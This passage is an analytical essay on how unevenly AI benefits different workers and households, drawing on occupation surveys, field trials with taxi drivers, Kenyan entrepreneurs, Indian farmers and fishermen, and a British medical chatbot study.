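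The index tracks the best models, which construction workers may not have used. Those on free plans may have had much weaker ones, and OpenAI's data showed that most users draw on little of a model's reasoning. The flat line is evidence that the arrival of better models did little for these workers, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if they used the best ones. The last wave, in May 2026, also came before that summer's releases, including the GPT-5.6 Luna model that free ChatGPT users got in August.

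Surveys differ on whether use of AI at work is still growing. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey both show the share of workers using AI still rising towards half, while a survey by Hartley and colleagues shows it falling.

### Use by occupation and task

The broad groups in the table combine very different jobs. Bick and colleagues pooled four waves to estimate the share of people in each detailed occupation who use generative AI for work. Computer and information research scientists have the highest share, at 87%. The share is 11% for general maintenance and repair workers, housekeeping cleaners and fast food workers, and 10% for painters. But it is 73% for industrial electronics repairers, who are in the same row of the table as the maintenance workers.

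The researchers call adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations. Use is lower for any particular task, and the highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Programmers and managers have high overall rates of use because different people use AI for different parts of the job.

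Several tasks with at least 20 respondents had no reported use, including driving trucks, preparing treatment areas for patients and inspecting electrical systems for defects. Zero users among 20 people is still compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, so these tasks may have some users.

Logs of chatbot conversations can't replace this kind of survey, because they exclude people who don't use the tool and rarely record the user's job. Editing written material accounts for more than 15% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data, but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Many other workers presumably edit as part of another task, such as writing a report or, for a roofer, a price quote.

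### Where predictions fail

Before they had data on actual use, researchers estimated each occupation's exposure, meaning how much AI could speed up its tasks. In a widely used version from 2024, Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a model with GPT-4's abilities could at least double productivity on each task. Bick and his co-authors compared such scores with what workers reported.

The score by Felten and colleagues accounts for the most variation in AI use between occupations, at 53%. The version of Eloundou's score that assumes the most capable AI accounts for 50%, and the version that assumes the least capable AI accounts for under 5%. This pattern looks more like what we would expect from powerful tools than from basic ones. But Yin and colleagues found in 2026 that such scores can change a lot when researchers use a newer model to produce them.

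The misses include manual jobs with far more use than expected, and desk or supervisory jobs with far less.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |
| Industrial electronics repairers | 34% | 73% |
| Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 30% | 56% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 21% | 49% |
| Food service supervisors | 52% | 26% |
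| Animal caretakers | 31% | 5% |
| Receptionists | 54% | 8% |

Chance probably exaggerates some of these gaps, because the table shows only the largest ones and an occupation needs only 20 respondents to qualify. If the true rate is 40% and 20 people answer, about one sample in eighteen will show 60% or more. But a sample is very unlikely to show 61% if the true rate is 20%.

Bick and his co-authors suggest that people in the jobs with surprisingly high use have more freedom to decide how they work, and more to gain from producing more. In a summary of the study, they add that these jobs involve gathering information, planning and communicating. Receptionists, by contrast, often follow fixed procedures and handle confidential records. This explanation fits a roofer who works for herself better than one on an hourly wage. However, they proposed it after seeing the results, and the survey didn't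 measure autonomy.

Occupation accounts for under 18% of the variation in whether individual workers use AI, so even a perfect list of an occupation's tasks would leave most of that variation unexplained. Exposure scores account for only 8 or 9%. A study of German workers by Lindenlaub and colleagues also found that the scores were only moderately good at predicting use across occupations.

### Different people in the same job

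Bick and his co-authors looked at more than 55,000 pairs of a worker and a task they do. The task accounts for 11% of the variation in whether the worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises that to 13%, and allowing for each worker's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for almost everything they can and others for nothing, even when they do similar work.

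One possible reason is that people who use AI for one task learn how to use it for others. Workers perform 4.7 tasks on average, and current users who were already using AI six months earlier use it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users do. But early users may use it for more tasks simply because they like new tools.

The researchers tried to separate learning from enthusiasm by looking at each worker's other tasks and how often *other* people used AI for them. Suppose two roofers both repair leaks, but one also writes marketing plans, for which many people use AI. If she is also more likely to ask AI about leaks, the reason may be that she has practiced using it for marketing. A rise of 10 percentage points in the use of AI for a worker's other tasks goes with a rise of 5 to 7 points for the task in question.

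The method assumes that enthusiasts don't move into jobs with more suitable tasks. The researchers compared people within broad groups of occupations, because tasks varied too little within narrower ones for the method to work well. So learning is plausible, but the evidence for it is not conclusive.

If this is right, some of the programmers' growing savings may come from practice instead of better models. Roofers have fewer tasks on which to start practising, since almost all of their work is physical. Roofers' use of the models could keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving, as more roofers found a first use worth the effort.

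### Gallup's figures

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, so it avoids one weakness of the online survey. But it covers people who work for organisations, which probably leaves out many self-employed roofers.

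Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the seven other industries. The figures group people by industry rather than by job, so a builder's accountant counts under construction. If use is higher among office staff, the figures overstate it among manual workers.

A year earlier, Gallup had found that 33% of employees in retail, 37% in healthcare and 38% in manufacturing used AI at least a few times a year, compared with 76% in technology. Some workers use AI without being asked to by their employer, including Walinski, who works at a Home Depot store. He told O'Brien and Sanders (2026), "The human interface part is really what a store like mine works on."

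Gallup also asks whether AI makes people more productive. Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, analysed answers from 23,717 employees in February 2026. Among those who used AI, healthcare workers and people in technical and professional roles were the most likely to report strong gains. Service workers and office support staff were more likely to report little, no or negative effect. Among users in leadership roles, 21% called the effect extremely positive, compared with 13% of those who don't manage anyone.

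These comparisons include only people who use AI, so they show more than a difference in how many people use it. Even among users, service workers tend to get less from it. The result for healthcare is harder to interpret, since the category may combine doctors who dictate notes with aides who lift patients. In the Real-Time Population Survey, only 10% of licensed practical and vocational nurses use AI for work.

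The results for office support staff are also hard to explain, because their time savings nearly tripled in the other survey. Gallup's question was about productivity and the other survey's was about hours, so their results can differ. Many staff may save a little time without feeling more productive, or a few who save a lot may account for most of the average.

How people use AI helps explain who benefits. The most common uses are ones a roofer could share with an office worker, but they are not the ones users most often say make them more productive. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of AI users told Gallup they used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research and 39% for general help with problems. Only 16% used it for coding, but 77% of those who did said it made them more productive, compared with 68%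 of those who used it for writing and 65% of those who used it for search.

Among people with one or two uses for AI, 45% reported higher productivity, compared with 90% of those with seven or more. Kemp points out that people who get more from AI may look for more uses, and that some jobs have more uses for it.

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, November 2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. This benefit is large only for people who used to spend a lot of time searching and writing. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) found that AI users are more likely to have good jobs already, so some of the advantages they report may come from the job rather than the tool.

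### Why surveys of the trades disagree

Companies that sell to tradespeople have published figures for AI use that range from 8% to 86%. Housecall Pro, which sells scheduling and invoicing software to home-service firms, puts it at 48%. Google and the British tool retailer Screwfix put it at 86%, but found that only 16% were getting significant value from it. The toolmaker DEWALT found that 8% use AI day to day.

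Much of this range could come from the wording of the questions. For the same employees in the same month, Gallup's figure for using AI a few times a year is more than three times its figure for daily use. A roofer who once asked a chatbot to explain a building rule has used AI, but it isn't part of her working day. Google and Screwfix's 16% comes closer to measuring usefulness than their 86% does, and it is also much closer to DEWALT's figure.

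A survey's result also depends on who answers it. A company that sells office software can most easily reach owners and managers, who do the quotations and invoices, while labourers may never see the survey. Suppose, to use invented rates, that 60% of owners and 25% of their employees use AI. If two-thirds of respondents were owners, the survey would show 48% using AI. If only a fifth were owners, it would show 32%, close to the 34% of construction workers in the Real-Time Population Survey. Housecall Pro's figure therefore needn't contradict the national one.

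Google and Housecall Pro also sell AI products, so high use is good publicity for them. DEWALT mainly sells power tools, so it has less obvious reason to want a high figure. A commercial interest can influence which question a company asks and which answer it puts in the headline, even if the figure is accurate. The Real-Time Population Survey is a better guide than the three companies' figures to the share of tradespeople who use AI at all, because its sponsors don't sell tools to the people it surveys and it weights its sample to resemble the workforce.

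It is less clear whether tradespeople use AI mostly for paperwork or for diagnosis. Bick and colleagues found that 46% of people who have to obtain formal documents or permission use AI for it, five times the predicted share. A roofer who needs a permit might do the same. But only 11% of people who estimate the costs of projects or operations use AI for that, compared with a predicted 28%, and nobody reported using it to record service or repair work. These rates cover everyone who does each task, in offices as well as on building sites. They suggest that people use AI much more for some kinds of paperwork than for others.

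AI use for diagnosis also looks uneven. Nobody reported using AI to inspect electrical systems for defects, but about three-quarters of the people who repair computers, office machines and industrial electronics use it for some part of their job. Their machines often come with manuals and error codes, which they can give to a chatbot. A roofer has neither for a leaking roof, so she has to find the source of the leak and describe it herself.

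## Field trials with drivers, farmers and small traders

Field studies can show what happens when people start using a tool they have never tried, which a survey of those people can't. Researchers have run such studies with taxi drivers, small business owners and farmers. The tools included a chatbot built on GPT-4 and a forecast of the likely date of the first rains.

### Finding the next passenger

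Taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, spend about 58% of their working time, excluding breaks, driving without a passenger. In December 2019 a technology company gave around 500 of them free use of AI Navi, an app that predicts demand from recent taxi trips and suggests a route where the driver is likely to find a customer. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, analysed 62,309 searches for customers by 520 drivers.

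Drivers chose when to switch on the app and used it mostly when customers were scarce, so the raw figures make it look harmful. Searches averaged 15.6 minutes with the app and 11.7 without it. The researchers compared each driver's searches with and without the app, adjusting for the part of the city and for demand in each hour of the month. In that comparison, the app cut search time by 5.1%, with a plausible range of about 1% to 9%. Fares per ride didn't change, so the app wasn't just sending drivers to people who wanted short trips.

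The gains went to drivers who had been slow to find customers in the two months before the trial. The app cut search time by 7.4% for the slowest third and 6.1% for the middle third, and made practically no difference to the fastest third. It had a levelling effect, as in customer support, but most of the gap between drivers remained. In similar conditions, the slowest third took about 67% longer than the fastest third to find a customer, and the app would reduce that to about 55%. Good drivers also do things that don't depend on prediction, such as stopping at the front of the line at a red light, where people can see them, and not following another empty taxi.

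If a driver used the app for every search, the 5.1% cut in search time would free 3% of the working day, enough for about 3% more rides. But drivers used it for only 5% of searches, and 319 of the 520 never tried it, so the average saving across all drivers was about a minute in a ten-hour shift. The slower drivers had much more to gain than the faster ones but used the app hardly more. Kanazawa and colleagues think the slower drivers' saving, just under a minute per search, may be too small to notice.

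A more accurate app might save drivers enough time for them to notice. But when one taxi finds a passenger sooner, another may lose that passenger. Only about 6% of the city's drivers had the app, so the trial can't show what would happen if they all did. Drivers might mostly take passengers from each other, while the passengers benefit from shorter waits.

### Advice for small businesses

AI Navi answers a single question that taxi drivers face many times a day. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment in Kenya with a much more general tool, an assistant built on GPT-4 that could advise on any part of a business. The researchers randomly chose which of 640 small business owners would get it.

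The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. As at Alibaba, access to the assistant was assigned at random, so earlier bad luck can't explain the result.

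The researchers found that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had instead suggested that the weaker owners did worse because they wanted help with harder problems. The newer explanation is based on more analysis, but it is still an inference, since nobody randomly assigned owners to follow particular suggestions. A stronger business may also have had the cash to carry out the better ideas. Looking back at the study later, the HBS AI Institute also emphasises the choice among suggestions rather than how often people use AI.

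If the difficulty is choosing among suggestions, a better model could help the weaker owners most. Suppose the assistant makes five suggestions, two that would raise profit by 20% and three that would lower it by 20%. An owner who can recognise a good suggestion gains 20%, while one who picks at random loses 4% on average. If a better model makes four good suggestions out of five, the first owner still gains 20%, but the second now gains 12% on average. The first model widened the gap between them by 24 percentage points, and the better model reduces that to 8.

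A model with better reasoning might not make better suggestions. Whether a café should cut its prices depends on what the café next door charges and how much cash the owner has, and the model doesn't have this information unless someone provides it. A more capable model might be better at getting it from the user. The experiment used only one assistant, so it can't show whether a better one would have prevented the losses.

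### What a forecast is worth to a farmer

A farmer deciding what to plant has a narrower problem, and it is simple enough to work out in numbers. Suppose the coming season is equally likely to be long or short, and a different crop suits each. The right crop earns 100 and the wrong one 60, so without a forecast the farmer expects 80. If he follows a forecast that is right with probability $q$, he expects

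$$100q + 60(1-q) = 60 + 40q$$

That is 84 when the forecast is right 60% of the time and 98 when it is right 95% of the time. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds the same 0.4 for this farmer until the forecast is perfect, whereas the roofer gained less and less from each further improvement in her paperwork tool.

A forecast helps a farmer only if he can act on it. Suppose he already has seed for the long-season crop, and switching to the short-season crop would cost him 10. When the forecast is for a short season, he can expect $50 + 40q$ if he switches and $100 - 40q$ if he doesn't, where $q$ is the probability that the forecast is right. He is better off switching only if $q$ is above 62.5%. If he can't afford other seed, even a perfect forecast doesn't help him.

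| Accuracy of forecast | Gain if he can choose freely | Gain if changing costs 10 | Gain if he can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 95% | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| 100% | 20 | 15 | 0 |

A loan for seed would move him from the last column to one of the others. With a 75% forecast, the loan would be worth more to him than any improvement in the forecast alone.

### Monsoon dates in Telangana

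In Telangana, in southern India, the growing season starts with the monsoon. When the rains come three weeks late, rice growers lose 2.7 to 4.5% of their yield and cotton growers lose 6.9 to 11.5%. Some farmers expect the rains up to four weeks earlier than others do, and those who expect them early invest more.

In 2022, Burlig, Jina and colleagues tested a forecast there of when the rains would start (*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, 2025). They divided 250 villages at random, offering farmers the forecast in 100, insurance against late rains in 50, and neither in the other 100. The Potsdam Institute makes the forecast by statistically analysing climate data from earlier in the year. It was available about 40 days before the rains, and would have been within a week of the true date in 37 of the previous 50 years. The researchers priced it so low that almost anyone who wanted it would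 buy it, and over 85% of the farmers offered it did.

Farmers spread ten beans over a calendar to show when they expected the rains to come. After the forecast, their expectations were 26% closer to the actual date than those of farmers in the comparison villages.

The forecast was for an average year, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rains and good news for those who had expected late rains. Most of the results in the table come from an earlier version of the study, *The value of forecasts* (2025). The last column, which leaves out farms that flooded in July, comes from J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*.

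| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Crop output | Farm profit | Farm profit without flooded farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rains | −22% | −25% | −$400 | −$341 |
| Average rains | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Late rains | +21% | +22% | −$65 | +$493 |

All these figures compare farmers who were offered the forecast with farmers who were not offered it but had expected the same kind of season. The changes in planting are fairly convincing, but the profit figures are not, because each group has only about 330 farmers, half of them without the forecast, and the flood ruined many of the extra crops.

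The first row still doesn't fit the expectation that better information raises earnings. Farmers who had been too optimistic and learned it in time earned $400 less from their land than equally optimistic farmers who never found out. They made perhaps $80 more from other businesses. The forecast may have led them to avoid a risk that happened to pay off that season. A farmer who can't afford a failed crop may sensibly accept a lower average profit in return for less risk, and a single season is too short to measure the losses this prevents.

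Spending on food rose by 7% per person, or about 93 cents a month. An index of living standards that also includes savings and possessions rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a little over half the effect of a large irrigation scheme in another study. These results are hard to reconcile with a University of Chicago web page's claim that early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes.

The forecast was valuable partly because it arrived early. Without it, farmers tended to hear that the monsoon had reached the southern tip of India, then wait for it to reach them. "Once the rain starts, it can be too late to make big important decisions," Amir Jina told the University of Chicago. A farmer who gets accurate news after buying his seed belongs in one of the right-hand columns of the first table.

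### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The forecasts combined two AI weather models, from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with 124 years of rainfall records, as Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026).

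The AI models alone didn't produce forecasts good enough to send out more than a week ahead. Forecasters usually check whether a model does better than the average date in past years, but a farmer knows more than that average because he can see whether the rains have started. In one region, based only on past dates, there is a 9% chance that the rains will arrive in the week after June 26. If they haven't arrived by June 26, the chance is 42%. A model could easily be more accurate than the first figure and still be less accurate than the farmer's own guess.

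Such a model can do harm. Suppose the farmer in the planting example can read the local signs well enough to choose the right crop 80% of the time, which gives him expected earnings of 92. If he instead follows a forecast that is right 75% of the time, his expected earnings fall to 90. The same forecast would raise the expected earnings of a farmer with no idea about the season from 80 to 90.

Aitken and colleagues therefore built the farmer's knowledge into the forecast. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, their blend outperformed that knowledge alone at every lead time up to four weeks. Accounting for whether the rains had started added about 10 percentage points on their accuracy scale at one week. Blending the sources added about 7 points over the better-performing AI model. They compare both gains to a major upgrade of a leading American weather model, so using a fact that any farmer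 could see improved the forecast about as much as a better model would.

The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early, on May 24, then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend was about 20% more accurate than a forecast based on past dates, and it predicted the pause. But in seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the first message went out after the local rains had begun, which no improvement in the weather models would have fixed.

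How much the farmers gained is less clear. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), between 31% and 52% of farmers surveyed in two states changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. The surveys had no comparison group, and farmers adjust their plans every year. The interviewers also worked for government call centres, so some farmers may have given the answer they thought the government wanted.

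PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) received the forecasts by recorded phone call and text message, while those in 61 other blocks received only the texts. Researchers then interviewed 2,058 farmers about their planting and harvests. PxD lists the study as complete but gives no results. When published, they will show the value of adding calls to texts, which could matter a lot to farmers who can't read, but not the value of the forecasts, because both groups received them.

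Aitken and his co-authors argue that changed decisions are a better test than profits, provided farmers understand the forecast. That condition matters because weaker business owners in Kenya also changed what they did, and lost money. A well-calibrated forecast comes with a probability, so a cautious farmer can wait for an 80% chance of rain while a neighbour with a well plants at 60%. The Kenyan owners had no comparable estimate of how likely a suggestion was to work.

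Even a small benefit would justify the messages, because they were so cheap. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) puts their cost at less than half a cent per farmer, or under $190,000 in total. If one farmer in a thousand gained $5, the gains would cover the cost.

India's weather office launched its own AI forecasts in May 2026, which Outlook Business says can predict the monsoon's arrival in each block up to four weeks ahead. The monsoon was late that year, and the office's separate forecast for Kerala, the first state the rains reach, was off by about nine days, five more than its stated margin of error, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). This error is weak evidence about the local forecasts, because the date in Kerala barely correlates with dates elsewhere in India. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, describe farmers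 running out of time to sow, and blame limited irrigation as well as weak local advice. Better forecasts could improve the advice, but farmers would still have limited irrigation.

### Fish prices by phone

A tool doesn't have to be intelligent to raise earnings. In northern Kerala, fishermen used to bring sardines back to their home beach without knowing what buyers there or elsewhere would pay. If too many boats landed at one beach, some fishermen threw their catch away, even when buyers a few miles up the coast had no fish. Mobile phone coverage reached three parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2000. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) used this difference in timing to compare beaches with and without coverage, using weekly surveys of 300 fishing units.

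Once fishermen in Kerala had phone coverage, they called ahead from their boats and sold where prices were best. Prices at different beaches soon became much more alike, and waste, previously 5 to 8% of the daily catch, disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, while the price consumers paid fell by 4%. Fishermen threw fewer fish back into the sea, so there were more to sell. If every Yokohama taxi had AI Navi, by contrast, drivers might mainly be competing for the same passengers.

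Jensen didn't assign the phones at random, and something else could have changed along the coast as coverage arrived. But similar changes followed in each area when it got phones, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

The fishermen already knew how to choose between two prices. The phones helped mostly by letting them find out the prices, which gave them new options. A more intelligent assistant on the phone might have compared fuel costs and prices a little better. A fisherman who had promised his catch to a lender in return for a loan would have gained little from a phone, with or without the assistant.

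### The role of general intelligence

The taxi app, the monsoon forecasts and the phones each informed a decision that workers already had to make. Drivers had to choose which way to turn, farmers what to plant, and fishermen where to land. Most could act on the information, and the usual outcome of the decision was easy to describe. The Kenyan assistant could do far more kinds of cognitive task than these tools, but its users had to decide what to ask and then which of several suggestions suited their business.

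The other three tools show that large gains in usefulness need not come from general intelligence. When accuracy made the difference, it was accuracy about rain or taxi demand. This comparison can't prove that a general tool is less useful, because the studies took place in different countries and measured different things, and the Kenyan owners had a harder problem than finding a passenger. It also can't show what a better language model would do, because none of the other three tools was a language model.

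A trial in Kenyan clinics suggests that a general model can do better when it helps with a specific decision. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinicians who had an assistant built on an OpenAI model with clinicians who didn't. The assistant checked the clinician's notes during the visit and raised an alert if something looked wrong, so the clinician didn't have to notice the problem or think of a question. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

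Clinicians work face to face with patients, but the assistant helped with the part of their work that they write down. They also needed active encouragement to use it. A home carer who notices that a patient is quieter than usual may not write it down, so a similar assistant would have nothing to check. None of these studies included home carers, factory workers or repair technicians.

Farmers might gain more from general models in another way. Aitken and his co-authors send farmers probabilities instead of instructions because they don't know who has a well, who has spare seed and who could survive a failed crop. A chatbot could ask the farmer about these things, explain in his own language what a 42% chance of rain means for him, and work out what each crop might earn him. This would take more general ability than predicting rain does. If the farmer couldn't tell good advice from bad, he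 could also have the same difficulty as the Kenyan business owners.

India has a government chatbot for farmers, Kisan e-Mitra, which works by voice in 11 languages. By December 2025 it had answered more than 9.3 million questions and was receiving over 8,000 a day, according to a Press Information Bureau report. That daily rate averages about one question every 26 years for each of the 76 million farmers with a government farmer ID. The chatbot mostly covers government payments, credit and insurance rather than what to plant. The same report describes a coconut grower who doubled his yield with an AI system that controls irrigation using soil sensors. This is a single case with no comparison farm, and the system also opened the valves, which a chatbot can't do.

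## Usefulness outside paid work

AI can help with few of the roofer's tasks at work, which is the main reason to expect her to gain less from it there than the programmer does. That reason may not apply at home, where she needs help with a tax form, a rash, her daughter's fractions and a noisy boiler. The programmer might need help with much the same things.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from American home computers to estimate how much of each household's time online went to websites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main things people do there. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the share was 10.0% in low-income households and 11.2% in high-income ones. Income is only a rough guide to occupation, but this gap is far smaller than the sevenfold one in the invented example of the two trades.

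### Who uses AI at home

In May 2026, 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI outside work, up from 36% in August 2024, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. They also found that the share of workers who used it for their jobs rose from 33% to 45% over the same period. The two figures cover different groups, because the first includes people without jobs.

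Education makes less difference to personal use of AI than to use at work. The EDU Ledger describes a survey of 1,163 adults in which 33% of workers with a degree used AI in their jobs, compared with 12% of those who had only finished high school. For at least one personal purpose, 67% of graduates and 46% of people with a high-school education used it. Graduates were therefore nearly three times as likely to use AI at work, but only about one and a half times as likely to use it personally. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) found that daily personal use was similar at all levels of education, although graduates were the most likely to use AI occasionally.

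Use also varies with income. Blank and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, someone had used ChatGPT on the home computer in 20% of the high-income households they studied and 13% of the low-income ones. They describe a widening divide because the gap had grown from 5 percentage points to 7 in a year. But use grew proportionally faster in the low-income households, so the relative gap narrowed slightly.

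People whose jobs have no use for AI, such as roofers, may also be less likely to use it at home, because they don't get the introduction to it that office workers get on the job. Bick and colleagues estimate that when people take up AI at work because their tasks suit it, they become about 50 percentage points more likely to use it in private. The plausible range is wide, from about 25 to 75 points, and the estimate assumes that AI enthusiasts don't seek out jobs with suitable tasks.

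In a University of Iowa (2026) survey, more people felt that AI had helped them personally than professionally. But more of them had used it for personal projects (over half) than at work (35%), so the result doesn't show that each user benefited more from personal use.

### What people ask for

Anthropic's June 2026 report classifies about 35% of weekday conversations with Claude as personal, and just under 50% of weekend conversations. At weekends people ask for less help with business letters and slides, and more with emotional support, medical questions and investments. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and people most often ask for advice about sleep at around 5 a.m. On the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

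A quarter of personal conversations produce an explanation, and 22% produce a recommendation. Only 6% produce a document, compared with 20% of conversations about work. People don't need to write well to ask for this kind of help. The typical request for a recipe or for guidance takes fewer than ten years of schooling to understand.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that looking for information, practical guidance and writing made up more than three-quarters of consumers' messages. Blank and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which OpenAI says that 69% of messages in its consumer app are unrelated to work.

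Opus, the most capable line of Claude models in Anthropic's report, handled 10% of conversations in the company's general-purpose apps, compared with 54% of sessions in its programming tool. A cheaper model may be good enough for a recipe or an email, but the strongest models also cost more, and many people never change the default. OpenAI would call some of this a capability overhang, meaning a gap between what models can do and what people use them for. The figures mix personal and work conversations, so they can't show how often someone with a worrying symptom got a weaker model than they needed.

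### What users would want to be paid

Because most people pay nothing for AI, sales figures are a poor measure of what it is worth to them. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $97 billion for 2024, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The main suppliers earned about $7 billion from it there that year. The pair's later estimates with co-authors, quoted earlier, had reached $183 billion a year by July 2026.

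Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked users whether they would give up AI for a month in exchange for sums of up to $500. To calculate an average value, they fit a curve to the share of users who refused at each price and measured the area under it up to $500. In March 2026, 12% of users refused $500. They account for $60 of the $124.50 average (0.12 × $500), and would account for more if the researchers had offered larger sums.

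The question covers all uses of AI, at work and at home, and nearly half of the people surveyed used it for their jobs. With other characteristics held equal, the median value was about $9 a month higher for those who did. That is a large difference when the overall median is $11, and it suggests that AI is worth less to a typical roofer who uses it only at home. Frequency of use made a larger difference, with a median about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent ones.

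Having a degree made no clear difference to how much money people asked for, whether or not the researchers adjusted for how much they used the tools. If education were a good measure of the skills that make AI valuable, graduates should have asked for more. But the survey included only people who already use AI, so it provides no evidence about those who tried it and stopped.

The median user's valuation at least tripled between July 2025 and March 2026, while the average rose by 27%. Ordinary users, not only enthusiasts, seem to have found more to do with AI. The survey can't separate the effect of better models from that of practice in either increase.

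Asking people how much money they would want to give up AI for a month may also miss what matters most at home. Someone who is healthy and has a working boiler and no forms due might accept $10, but refuse $500 in the month a parent falls ill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up AI for a year.

### Faster chores, more leisure

Blank and colleagues tried to measure how ChatGPT affects the way households spend their time. They compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 on about 43,000 home computers. A language model sorted 160,000 websites into productive ones (such as sites for shopping, schoolwork and job hunting), leisure ones, and ones used for both.

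The researchers used each household's browsing in 2021 to predict how useful ChatGPT would be to it, then checked whether browsing changed more in the households with more to gain. They did this because directly comparing households with and without ChatGPT would be misleading, since something like losing a job can change both a person's browsing and their interest in AI. They estimate that taking up ChatGPT multiplied time on leisure sites by about 4.5 and left time on productive sites unchanged.

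People mostly seemed to use ChatGPT for productive tasks. In the half-hours when they opened it, they spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, and coursework, design and job-search sites were unusually common. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made online chores faster and that households spent the saved time on leisure.

The study estimates this effect using days when rain keeps people indoors and online. On those days, the logarithm of time on productive sites rises about two-thirds as much as the logarithm of time on leisure sites. By that rule, productive browsing should have almost tripled alongside the jump in leisure browsing. There was practically no increase, and the study's model attributes the shortfall to greater efficiency. Its preferred estimate is that people with ChatGPT get 76% to 176% more done per hour of productive browsing.

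One difficulty with this account is that if households spent as long as before on productive sites, they saved no time there for games and videos. Total browsing more than tripled in the estimates, so the extra hours must have come from something the records don't cover, such as television, sleep or browsing on a phone. Households may well have got more done in the same time, but the study doesn't measure that.

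The estimates are also very imprecise. The margin of error on leisure browsing runs from an increase of about a tenth to an eighteenfold one, and time on productive sites could have fallen by more than half or more than doubled. The estimates rest on small differences between households. Those one standard deviation higher on the predicted usefulness of ChatGPT were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used it, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4% more. The method attributes the whole 4% to the extra 2.5 in every hundred households that used ChatGPT, so if anything else made these households browse a little more for fun, the estimate would be far too high. The absence of any such difference between households in the year before ChatGPT appeared supports the estimate.

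The study is reasonable evidence that people use ChatGPT at home to get things done, but weak evidence about how much time it saves them. It covers only chores that people do on a computer, which leaves out cooking, cleaning and laundry. Since it ends in 2024 and doesn't compare models, it can't show whether a better model would have saved more time.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

A trial in Britain measured whether people made better decisions with a chatbot's help. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults to imagine that they had a medical problem at home (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten cases, including a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best of five responses to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that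 someone in each case should consider.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

When given the cases directly, the models identified at least one relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so only about a third of the time, which was worse than people without them. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56% of cases, while people using them did so in at most 44%, about the same as people without them.

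The transcripts show where the answer got lost.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full case | 95% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 69% |
| The participant puts one in the final answer | 34% |

The difference between the first two rows arose mostly because the models lacked information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them, the opening message left out facts the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

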